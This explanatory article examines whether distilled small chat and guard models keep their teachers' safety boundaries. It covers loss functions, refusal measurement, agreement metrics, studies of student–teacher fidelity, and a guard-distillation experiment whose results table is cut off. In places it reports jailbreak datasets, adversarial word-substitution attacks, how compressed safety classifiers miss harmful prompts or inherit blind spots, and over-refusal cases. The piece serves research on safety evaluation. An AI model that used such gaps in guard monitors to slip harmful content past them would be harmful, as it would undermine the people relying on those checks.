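# Do distilled small models keep their teacher's safety boundaries?

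## What distillation copies and what a safety boundary is

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Developers use it because a student costs less to run, answers faster and fits on hardware too small for its teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and its usual form. It built on work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had compressed a large collection of models into a single one. Companies and researchers now distil chat models, and also guard models, which classify prompts or responses as harmful or harmless.

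Both kinds of system have a safety boundary, which separates the requests a model refuses or flags from those it answers or passes. A student can match its teacher's average safety score but refuse or flag different requests, because the average doesn't show how each request was handled. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls this mismatch "safety-boundary loss" and argues that an equal headline score doesn't justify assuming an equal boundary.

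### What the student learns from

In response-based distillation, the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, either text or labels. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three open models on its replies. Guard models are distilled the same way. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to label roughly 97,000 prompts, then trained much smaller classifiers on those labels.

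In logit-based distillation, the student learns from more than the teacher's final label or next word. Before a model chooses either, it computes a score (a logit) for every option and converts the scores into probabilities. The student trains to match the whole set of probabilities. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an image classifier looking at a BMW. It may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and such ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that if several classes get high probability, the input probably lies close to a decision boundary. A student trained only on labels doesn't get this information, because a prompt that the teacher rates 51% likely to be harmful and one that it rates 99% likely are both labelled "unsafe". Zhang and colleagues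 could not use logits because o1-mini does not expose them.

One formula covers the usual cases. For an input $x$ with label $y$, teacher probabilities $p$ and student probabilities $q$, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\big[-\log q(y \mid x)\big] + \alpha \sum_k p(k \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(k \mid x)}{q(k \mid x)}$$

averaged over the training inputs (and, for text, over every token, that is, every word or piece of a word). The left-hand term is the cross-entropy on the label, which is small when the student gives the label a high probability. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and grows as they part. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance. With $\alpha = 0$ and the teacher's own output as $y$, the formula describes response-based distillation. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026),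 in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, set $\alpha = 0.5$ for chat models, while Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the true labels than on the teacher.

Hinton and colleagues also divide all logits by a temperature $T$ before computing the probabilities in the teacher term. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, so small probabilities count for more during training. It also shrinks the term's gradients by a factor of about $T^2$, so Hinton and colleagues multiply the term by $T^2$.

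This loss gives no special weight to the safety boundary. Suppose a teacher gives a prompt a 55% probability of being unsafe and the student gives it 45%. With a threshold of 50%, their decisions differ, and the divergence is 0.02. If the teacher gives 99% and the student 90%, their decisions agree, but the divergence is 0.07. The loss is more than three times as large for the mismatch that leaves the decision unchanged. It also constrains the student only on the inputs that the developers chose for training, so if few of those lie near the boundary, training does little to determine where the student's boundary will be.

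### Refusals and thresholds

A chat model has no explicit safety boundary, so a person or another model has to judge whether each reply is a refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) sorts replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. In a partial refusal, for example, a model might decline to discuss "killing time" at an airport and then suggest ways to pass the time. Researchers who count replies only as compliance or refusal have to decide where partial refusals go, and that decision can move the measured boundary even when the model hasn't changed.

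Their test set also includes a clear example of a borderline pair. A question about how to kill a Python process is harmless because it concerns stopping a computer program, but a model should refuse the same question about a person. The wording is mostly the same and the correct decisions are opposite, so a student that has learned its teacher's sensitivity to the word "kill", but not the distinction between stopping a program and killing a person, will get one of the two wrong.

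A guard model's safety boundary is closer to a literal line. In *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the model reads a prompt or response together with written guidelines and produces "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. The probability of "unsafe" serves as a score, and the operator flags everything above a chosen threshold. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a variant that separately adds up the probabilities of all spellings of "yes" and of "no" among the most likely first tokens, so that differences in capitalization don't distort the score.

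A distilled student can learn to recognize a class but set the threshold for it in the wrong place. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the handwritten digits used to train a student. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias for the class "3" was too low. When the researchers raised the bias to the value that worked best on the test set, the total fell to 109 errors, only 14 of them on threes. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. A distilled guard could fail in the same way, ranking prompts much as its teacher does but with all its scores shifted, so that a threshold of 0.5 would divide the prompts at a different point.

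Even for a single model, where to draw the line between safe and unsafe is partly a matter of policy. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, found that doubling the share of safe examples in a balanced training set made a guard reclassify some borderline test items from unsafe to safe. The team then trained models on differently balanced data and labelled items "controversial" when the models classified them differently. The finished guard has two modes that differ only in how they treat controversial items. Strict mode counts them as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. On ToxicChat, a set of labelled user prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 score (a combined accuracy measure, defined below) of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another set, Aegis, strict mode scores higher, with 91.4 against 76.0 for loose mode.

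### Measuring a boundary

Agreement is the share of inputs on which teacher and student give the same decision, whether or not the decision is correct. For $n$ inputs with teacher decisions $d_T$ and student decisions $d_S$,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[d_T(x_i) = d_S(x_i)\big]$$

and the disagreement rate is one minus this.

The other measures need labels marking which inputs are harmful. The unsafe-response rate, also called the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate, is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer from a chat model. It depends on the judge that decides what counts as harmful, and on details such as reply length. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that the number of tokens a model may generate could change the rate by up to 30% under the metrics of earlier papers. Over-refusal is the opposite error,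 refusing or flagging a harmless request. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *WildGuard* that a reply to the Python question is harmless whether the model explains the command or declines to. Refusals therefore need a separate label, because the unsafe-response rate can't detect over-refusal.

For a guard model, recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. Over-refusal becomes the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs flagged. The counts that da Cruz Filho and colleagues report for 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts give a worked example, with their teacher beside a student one-sixteenth its size:

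| Measure | Calculation | Teacher (8 billion parameters) | Student (0.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | flagged harmful / all harmful | 4,241 / 5,761 = 73.6% | 4,078 / 5,761 = 70.8% |
| Precision | flagged harmful / all flagged | 4,241 / 4,270 = 99.3% | 4,078 / 4,101 = 99.4% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 84.6% | 82.7% |
| False-positive rate | flagged harmless / all harmless | 29 / 600 = 4.8% | 23 / 600 = 3.8% |

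Both models' precision figures are inflated because nine in ten of these test prompts are harmful. If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, and the teacher kept the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would be about 13%. Precision and F1 are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of harmful prompts.

Three test sets recur in the experiments. XSTest tests whether a model refuses 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. HarmBench tests whether an attacker can get a model to exhibit any of 510 harmful behaviours. WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues' dataset, tests whether a classifier recognises harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals, in both direct and adversarial wording.

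### Three comparisons

"The student lost safety" can mean that it differs from its teacher, that it is less safe than it was before distillation, or that it makes more errors than some outside standard allows. Studies often mix up these meanings, but a student can lose safety in one sense and not in the others.

Comparing a student with its teacher tells a developer whether the student can replace the larger model. The natural measure is how often the two agree, but some agreement comes simply from both models being right. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. Wang notes that disagreement can also be an improvement, as when a student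 drops some of its teacher's over-refusals.

Comparing the student with itself before distillation isolates what the training did. It applies where the student was already a working chat model with safety training of its own, as in the experiments of Budathoki and colleagues, who distilled on harmless instructions. In one of their settings, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 26.7% of the unsafe instructions in a test set called SORRY-Bench before distillation and 26.4% after. By its own past standard it lost nothing. Yet the 8-billion-parameter Llama that served as the basis for its teacher complied with only 13.3%. A small Gemma model shows the reverse. Its unsafe-response rate on HarmBench rose from 11.6% to 14.3%, a loss against its former self, but the larger Gemma stood at 14.1%, so a comparison of those two scores would suggest a faithful copy. (Both figures for the larger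 models come from before the fine-tuning that turned them into teachers, so neither is an exact teacher score.)

Scoring both models against independent labels reveals the errors they share. In the table above, the teacher and the student each miss more than a quarter of the harmful prompts. Comparing the student only with the teacher would hide this, because the student performs nearly as well. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues therefore did not use their teacher to label the test set. If they had, every score would have measured only agreement with the teacher.

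Comparing each model's results with independent labels also has a limit, because the totals don't show whether the models missed the same prompts. The teacher missed 1,520 harmful prompts and the student 1,683. The two disagree on 2.8% of the harmful prompts if the student missed everything the teacher missed plus 163 more, but on 56% if their misses don't overlap at all. The recall gap is under three points in both cases, so only a prompt-by-prompt comparison can distinguish them.

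### Why averages hide the edge

Agreement over a whole test set can still look excellent while the boundary has moved, because most inputs are nowhere near it. Suppose that 2% of inputs are borderline, and that the student departs from its teacher on 30% of those and on 0.5% of the rest. Then

$$0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.005 = 0.0060 + 0.0049 = 0.0109$$

so total disagreement is only 1.1%, and a developer could truthfully report 98.9% agreement. In 10,000 inputs there would be 109 disagreements, 60 of them among the 200 borderline cases. The student would be sixty times as likely to depart from its teacher on a borderline request as on an ordinary one.

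Even if disagreement on borderline inputs doubled to 60%, the average disagreement would rise only from 1.1% to 1.7%, a change that a developer could easily put down to noise. Enlarging an ordinary test set helps slowly, since 1,000 inputs would contain about 20 borderline ones and about six disagreements among them. It is more efficient to collect borderline inputs on purpose, as XSTest does with its matched prompts, and to report disagreement on them separately.

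## Students that match their teacher's accuracy but not its answers

Most of the evidence that a student can match its teacher's score and still give different answers comes from ordinary tasks, such as recognising images, rating film reviews and finding flaws in code. None of the experiments in this section tests refusals or harm detection, so they only suggest what may happen to a safety boundary. But these simpler tasks let researchers train hundreds of small models under nearly identical conditions and separate causes of disagreement that would be hard to tell apart in a chat model.

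### An identical student that still disagrees

Stanton and colleagues started with a case in which distillation works. Their teacher was LeNet-5, a five-layer image classifier, trained on only 200 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A teacher trained on the full set would have scored over 99% and left few errors to copy, whereas this one was 84% to 86% accurate. The student had the same architecture and learned only from the teacher's probabilities, on the 60,000 MNIST training images and up to about 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. With enough of these images, teacher and student gave the same answer on over 99% of the test set. The teacher was wrong on roughly 15% of that set, so the student must have reproduced more than nine in ten of its mistakes.

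The result changed when the researchers moved to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and to ResNet-56, a much deeper network. Teacher and student again had the same architecture, and the researchers again left out the true labels to give the student the best chance of copying the teacher. Agreement on the test set rose as they added synthetic images to the training set, but it stayed below 80% even with the largest training set.

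They found similar gaps on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and on IMDB film reviews, which a text classifier labeled as positive or negative. In some runs, the teacher was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks.

| Task | Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | One network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
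| IMDB reviews | Five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | One network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | Five networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

The film reviews are the closest of these tasks to harm detection because there are only two possible answers, so whenever teacher and student disagree, exactly one of them is right. In the first row, they disagree on 13.5% of reviews, and the student is one point more accurate. The student must therefore have fixed the teacher's errors on about 7.3% of reviews and made new errors on about 6.3%. A developer who compared only the accuracies would see a one-point improvement and miss the new errors.

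### How much of the agreement is copying

High agreement can also mislead, because two accurate models often agree even if neither learned from the other. In the earlier example of three unrelated models, the 75% model would look like a better copy of the 95% model than the 55% model would, although neither was distilled from it.

Based only on their accuracies in the first row of the table, the two models could agree on anywhere from about 60% to 99% of reviews. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 68%. That baseline is too low because some reviews are hard for every model, so models tend to fail on the same ones.

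Stanton and colleagues therefore used a trained control. In addition to the first teacher's student, they distilled a second student from an independent teacher, using the same procedure. They measured how often this second student agreed with the first teacher, whose outputs it had never seen. If both students agree with the first teacher equally often, the agreement comes from both being good at the task. The difference between their agreement rates measures how much distillation from the first teacher added.

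On CIFAR-100, students of a different teacher often agreed with the teacher nearly as much as the student trained to imitate it did. An agreement figure in the mid-80s could therefore reflect very little copying of that teacher's particular answers, and it is hard to interpret without the same figure for students of a different teacher.

### Why the copy fails

Limited student capacity can't be the main cause here, because the students with the same architecture as their teachers could have matched them perfectly by learning the same weights. Stanton and colleagues also tried students deeper than the individual networks in the teacher ensemble. Doubling the depth raised test agreement by only two to three points, and going from 56 to 110 layers improved accuracy but not agreement. Switching to VGG, another type of network, didn't help either, and agreement was no higher than 85%.

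This rules out capacity as the main cause in their experiments. But their students were roughly as large as the single networks they learned from, so the results don't show that compression is harmless. A guard model with a sixteenth of its teacher's parameters may have a capacity problem in addition to whatever made the identical students fail.

One of the two remaining explanations was that the distillation data were insufficient, since many different students can match the teacher on the training inputs and still differ on other inputs. Stanton and colleagues tested this by varying the images, using rotations, colour changes, synthetic pictures and blends of two pictures. With a five-network teacher, blended images with a temperature of 4 gave the highest agreement, 86%, but ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature already gave 84.5%. Random noise and pictures from an unrelated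 dataset gave worse results.

They also asked whether the student was seeing the wrong images. A teacher is usually very confident on its own training data, so its probabilities on that data may carry less information than its probabilities on new inputs. They split the CIFAR-100 training set in two, trained teachers on one half, and distilled students on that half, on the other half, or on both. Students trained on the unseen half agreed more with the teacher, but the best agreement was still only around 85%.

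The evidence was stronger for the other explanation, that training fails to find a student that matches the teacher even on the distillation data. With 50,000 synthetic images added, a ResNet-56 student with the same architecture as its teacher matched it on 95% of the images the student had trained on. With rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined, agreement fell to 60%. In a simplified experiment with the smaller ResNet-20, longer training helped slightly, raising agreement on the training data from 79% after 300 passes to 83% after 5,000 passes, which is far more than developers normally use.

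To find out what would let the student succeed, the researchers started it partway between random weights and the teacher's finished weights:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, training settled on a poor solution and the student disagreed with its teacher on many images. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Good solutions existed, but training reached them only from a nearby starting point. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights did not help, with test agreement of 77.1% compared with 77.2% from a random start.

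The two problems also conflict, because more varied data give the student more chances to learn how the teacher behaves but make the training problem harder to solve. The combined image changes produced the lowest agreement with the teacher on the training data, but higher agreement on the test data than several milder changes did.

It is unclear how far this diagnosis applies to language models. A student chat model usually starts from a pretrained model, sometimes one from the teacher's own family, whereas the students that got stuck in these experiments started from random weights or close to them. Pretraining might put a student near enough to its teacher to avoid the problem, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

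### When closer copying lowers accuracy

In the ResNet-56 experiment, the student trained on the fewest images was more accurate than its teacher. Students trained on more images agreed with the teacher more and were less accurate. A student can beat its teacher only by disagreeing with it, so a student that copies a mediocre teacher more closely loses that advantage.

With a three-network ensemble as teacher, closer agreement went with slightly higher accuracy, because the student could now learn things from the teacher that it could not learn alone. The relation was still loose. In the split-data experiment, students trained on the teacher's own half of the data were more accurate than those trained on the other half, although they agreed with the teacher less. Among students of ensembles, the one closest to its teacher was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.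 A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% probability are right. Good calibration could matter more than a small gain in accuracy for a guard model, because its operator sets a threshold on its scores.

Later work qualifies the conclusion that agreement and accuracy are only loosely connected. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied how much data the student had relative to its teacher. For each amount, they trained two identical students, one on the teacher's probabilities and one on the true labels. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 data, the label-trained student scored 35.4% and distillation added 25.5 points. With all the data, the label-trained student scored 74.4% and distillation added 2.1 points.

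They then compared each distilled student with its label-trained twin. Across datasets and amounts of data, larger gains in agreement with the teacher correlated strongly with larger gains in accuracy. Agreement always fell short of 100%, as it had for Stanton and colleagues. The two studies are consistent if copying helps mainly when the teacher has learned something that the student couldn't have learned from its own data. Imitation would then help a student with a tenth of the data much more than a student identical to its teacher with all the data, which has almost nothing to gain and may do better by departing from the teacher.

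When Lanzillotta and colleagues also replaced the teacher's probabilities with only its top answer, the benefit of distillation shrank, especially with little data. This matters for guard models and chat models distilled from labels or text, which never receive the probabilities. But most of this evidence comes from images, and the researchers found that distillation changed the internal features of language models differently.

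The link between a student's performance and its agreement with its teacher appears weaker in larger language models. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen and Llama students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Distillation raised the average performance of the smallest models by up to about 10%. For the mathematics and common-sense tasks, the researchers measured how often the student's final answer matched its teacher's and calculated the Spearman correlation between this agreement and student performance. The correlation is 1 if the rankings by agreement and by performance are identical, −1 if they are reversed and near 0 if they are unrelated.

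The correlation was negative on all six mathematics tests, but statistically significant only on MultiArith (−0.63) and SVAMP (−0.37), both collections of arithmetic word problems. The correlations on the common-sense tests ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was significant. Ramesh and colleagues take the negative results to mean that effective students depart from their teachers. This goes somewhat further than the data allow, because the correlations pool students of different sizes and don't show what would happen if a particular student copied its teacher more closely. But they do show that a developer can't infer from a student's performance that it agrees with its teacher.

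Agreement can still be high in such models, and it reached 94.5% on MultiArith for small Qwen students of a 14-billion-parameter teacher. But the students weren't also compared with a teacher they hadn't been trained on, and two models that both solve easy sums will agree without any copying. Matching answers also didn't guarantee matching reasoning. Overlap in wording between the teacher's and student's working was only weakly related to how well the student performed.

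### Which answers the student copies

A single agreement figure combines agreement on the teacher's correct answers with agreement on its mistakes. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) separated the two in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, a study of more than 4,000 image, sound and text models. One control was a model with the teacher's or the student's architecture, trained only on true labels. The other was trained with the same distillation procedure, but the teacher's probabilities were replaced with equal probabilities for every class, which carry no information about the teacher.

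Let $A_{\text{right}}$ be a model's agreement with the teacher on inputs that the teacher gets right, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ its agreement on inputs that the teacher gets wrong. For a student $S$, teacher $T$ and control $B$, the effect of distillation is

$$\Delta_{\text{right}} = A_{\text{right}}(S,T) - A_{\text{right}}(B,T), \qquad \Delta_{\text{wrong}} = A_{\text{wrong}}(S,T) - A_{\text{wrong}}(B,T)$$

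If the second difference is larger, distillation has increased agreement more on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers.

The strongest effect appeared in Nano-GPT, a small text model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare. A control trained without the teacher disagreed with it on 24.6% of characters, while the most strongly distilled student disagreed on 18.2%. Agreement rose by up to 10 points on the teacher's errors, but by just over 2 points on its correct predictions. When the student was half as wide as the teacher, the largest gains were smaller, at 6.3 points on errors and 1.9 points on correct predictions.

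In some image experiments, distillation barely changed how often the student and teacher disagreed. When the ResNet-50 teacher fitted its training data almost perfectly, distillation reduced disagreement with an identical student only from 15.3% to 15.1%. The researchers then trained a teacher on altered images, which improved its test accuracy but left it less certain on the training set. With this teacher, distillation reduced disagreement from about 19.5% to 13.6%, and agreement on the teacher's errors rose by about 12 points, far more than agreement on its correct answers. The control that received equal probabilities often had the best accuracy in these image experiments, so an accuracy gain after distillation doesn't prove that the student learned anything from its teacher.

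Part of the asymmetry may be a ceiling effect. When the teacher is right, a competent control usually agrees with it already, so distillation can't raise agreement much. There are many ways to be wrong, so a control rarely makes the same errors as the teacher by chance, and copying is easiest to detect in those errors. The results are still strong evidence that students pick up their teacher's errors, but weaker evidence that distillation transfers errors more readily than correct answers.

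Mason-Williams and colleagues trace the mechanism to the loss function. In the notation used earlier, with teacher probability $p_k$, student probability $q_k$ and weight $\alpha$ on the teacher, the gradient for the score of a wrong answer $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = q_k - \alpha p_k$$

Training lowers the student's score for that answer when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative, so on a single example the student settles at $q_k = \alpha p_k$. Suppose a teacher assigns 70% probability to a wrong answer and 20% to the right one. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the loss is smallest when the student assigns 63% to the wrong answer and 28% to the right one, so the student repeats the error even though it has seen the correct label. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the probabilities are 35% and 60%, so the student favors the right answer. When a developer trains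 a student on a teacher's outputs alone, there is no correct label to offset the teacher's errors.

To test whether a specific fault would pass from teacher to student, the researchers trained a Nano-GPT teacher on text in which they had changed every "the" to "tha". They then gave models prompts ending in "th" and counted how often each completed the word as "tha" or "the". The teacher produced "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times, while controls trained on labels without this teacher produced "tha" about 106 times and "the" 665 times. How much of the fault a student picked up depended heavily on the weight given to the teacher's outputs during distillation. At a weight of 0.9, the student came close to the teacher, producing "tha" 436 times and "the" 344 times. At 0.5 it produced "tha" 199 times, and at 0.1 it was indistinguishable from the controls.

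If guard models behave the same way, a student could inherit its teacher's blind spots even when the two agree only modestly overall, and comparing their answers would not reveal those blind spots.

### Different students of one teacher

Repeating the same distillation can produce a different student, which the comparisons so far have not considered. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, used biomedical questions to distill GPT-2, an early language model, into groups of students based on its smaller relative, DistilGPT2. They compared the answers by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how similar the lists were.

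When they kept the teacher's answers fixed and added noise to the students' starting weights, even a little noise could make a student less like its teacher and the students less like each other. When they fixed both the starting weights and the teacher's answers, 20 students were nearly identical. Comparable noise had little effect on small networks on a simple prediction task. A developer who distils a language model once and measures its agreement with the teacher has therefore measured only that student, and a second run from different starting weights could give a different result.

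The teacher's own randomness is a second source of variation. A chat model can respond to the same prompt differently each time, but standard distillation keeps one response per prompt. If a teacher refuses a borderline request six times out of ten, the training set would contain either a refusal or an answer, with no sign that the teacher often gives the other. Cui and Pei found in one experiment that the responses of students trained this way varied less than the teacher's. In another, they varied slightly more, so the direction of the effect isn't settled.

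Combining five teacher answers per prompt by averaging raised the students' similarity to the correct answers from 0.319 to 0.365. It didn't make separately trained students more alike, as the variance between them went from 0.015 to 0.017. This similarity measure also tracks general meaning, so it is poorly suited to assessing safety. Two replies can discuss the same dangerous topic in similar words when only one of them includes the instructions.

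### Inputs unlike the training data

All the agreement figures above come from test inputs similar to the training data. Disagreement can grow when the inputs change, and some of the clearest measurements of this come from code models. Researchers can rename a variable or rearrange a statement without changing what the program does, then check whether the model's answer changes, a method software engineers call metamorphic testing. The correct answer stays the same, so a model that changes its answer is wrong on at least one version.

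Panichella (2025), in *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, tested compressed models that were about as accurate as the originals on code tasks. One task was clone detection, deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. After minor edits, such as replacing parameter names with synonyms, the compressed models were more than five times as likely to misclassify clones (a 440% higher probability). Overall, he found them four times less robust than the original models. To address this, he added robustness to such edits to the goals of distillation.

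A later framework, MetaCompress, compares teacher and student on pairs of equivalent programs. Its developers tested students distilled from two code models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, by three methods, on clone detection and security vulnerability prediction. Wang, who wants developers to publish a statement of what each student has lost, cites the two main results. MetaCompress detected behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy scores had missed, and under adversarial attack the students' performance dropped by up to 285% more than their teachers'. If an attack cut a teacher's score by 10 points, a student at that extreme would lose 38.5. Both figures are maxima, so a typical student may do considerably better.

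*Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (Rai, Pal and Awekar, 2024) compared BERT-large, a language model with 340 million parameters, with five smaller BERT models on ordinary text. For BERT-large and each smaller model, it divided the number of test questions both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The result was 0.53 for BERT-base, the largest of the five, 0.41 for DistilBERT and 0.22 for Tiny-BERT, the smallest. A low figure is partly inevitable when one model makes many more errors than the other. But each smaller model also correctly answered some questions that BERT-large got wrong, so none of them simply repeated BERT-large's errors and added more.

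They then attacked all six models on film reviews by replacing a few important words with words of similar meaning:

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 94.4% | 56.4% |
| BERT-base | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| DistilBERT | 92.2% | 34.4% |
| Tiny-BERT | 85.1% | 11.0% |

DistilBERT was only two points behind BERT-large before the attack and 22 points behind after it. This comparison doesn't show that distillation reduced robustness. DistilBERT's teacher was BERT-base, which wasn't itself distilled from BERT-large and did worse than DistilBERT under attack. The attack also used BERT-base to choose the replacement words, which may have made it especially effective against that model. Rai and colleagues found that similar accuracy on normal reviews didn't predict similar accuracy on altered ones. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*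 (2026) points to earlier findings that compression can also alter a model's fairness and social biases without any change in standard performance measures.

Image researchers have deliberately tried to distil robustness to attacks that make small changes to an image's pixels so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Adversarially robust distillation, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) traces to Goldblum and colleagues, adds these altered images to the part of the loss that matches student to teacher. The student is then trained to follow a robust teacher under attack as well as on clean images.

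Even this doesn't transfer robustness reliably. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) reports that a more robust teacher often fails to make the student more robust, and sometimes makes it less so. Lee and Chung attribute this to a consistent group of training images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. If the teacher is confident about those images, the student memorises accidental patterns in them, which eventually overwhelm the useful ones. If the teacher is uncertain, training pushes the student less towards memorising. They prove this within a theoretical model, and in their experiments the teacher's uncertainty on those images strongly indicated how robust the student would be.

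*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) gives a different explanation, based on experiments with a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100. The attacks used in training are designed to fool the student, and many don't fool a strong teacher. Robustness transferred better when more attacks fooled both models, so the proposed method gives those examples more weight. In both explanations, the outcome depends on how the teacher and student behave on particular hard examples. A developer who picks the teacher with the best average robustness could therefore get a less robust student than a weaker teacher would have produced.

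## Harm classifiers distilled to a fraction of their size

Harm detection allows a more direct test than film reviews or photographs, because a guard model and its student can process the same prompt and either flag it or let it pass. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues ran one of the fullest tests of this kind. Their teacher was Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters. Guards of that size take seconds to answer on a computer without a graphics processor, and the team wanted students that could answer in a fraction of that time on the same hardware. The largest student was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that generates its verdict as text. DistilBERT (66 million parameters) and MiniLM (22 million) are encoders, which process the whole prompt in one pass and output a score for each type of harm. The team also trained two simple networks of about 4 million parameters and a baseline that only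 counts words and letter sequences.

### Labels from one teacher

The researchers collected roughly 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. The datasets used different labeling schemes, so the team had the teacher, Llama Guard 3, relabel every prompt. It classified each prompt once, either as safe or under a specific hazard, and the team mapped each hazard to one of seven categories, such as self-harm or harmful advice.

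The students also inherited the teacher's mistakes through these labels, and the researchers identified two kinds. One source consisted of 1,711 synthetic texts containing personal data, which the teacher often failed to flag as sensitive information, so the team added that label to all of them. HarmBench and a similar set, AdvBench, contain only harmful requests, so any "safe" label there was wrong. The team relabeled about 140 of these mislabeled prompts using the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, then 11 more using the original dataset labels, and dropped the remaining 90.

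These overrides made little difference. When the team trained one of the 4-million-parameter networks without them, its score rose slightly on clean prompts and fell slightly on adversarial ones, both within noise. But the overrides affected fewer than 2,000 of the 75,000 training prompts in that comparison, and only in datasets built in a way that exposed the teacher's errors. In a dataset that mixes harmful and harmless prompts, the team can't tell which harmful prompts the teacher wrongly passed, so those errors stay in the training labels.

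Relabelling by a teacher can also remove errors. In *Protect* (2025), which describes guard models for businesses, a teacher changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly by clearing text wrongly marked as a violation. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes splitting the training data in two and using models trained on each half to correct the labels of the other, with a 32-billion-parameter model as teacher. But a teacher that changes a fifth of the labels may be fixing careless annotation or replacing one safety policy with another, and people have to read a sample of the changes to tell which.

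### A test set the teacher never labelled

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues divided the 6,361 test prompts into four slices and took their labels from the source datasets. They used the first slice, of 1,585 prompts, for development and model selection. The clean slice has 1,176 prompts from AILuminate, a public industry benchmark, and gives the main result because it has a reasonable number of prompts in each category. The adversarial slice has 3,000 prompts from ALERT and tests whether detection still works when the phrasing is hostile. All the prompts in these three slices are harmful, so the team added 600 harmless ones, many of which resemble violations, to measure over-refusal.

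The test set's harmless prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the students had already seen similar text, which may have helped them avoid false alarms. The team also had to convert each benchmark's categories into its own seven and didn't check the result against human judgement, so some of the errors below may come from the conversion.

The main score is macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the seven categories. A model loses points if it flags a prompt under the wrong category, so macro-F1 can be low even when the model stops most harmful prompts. Every model used a threshold of 0.5. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

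| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, clean | Macro-F1, adversarial | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7% (17.5–23.8) |
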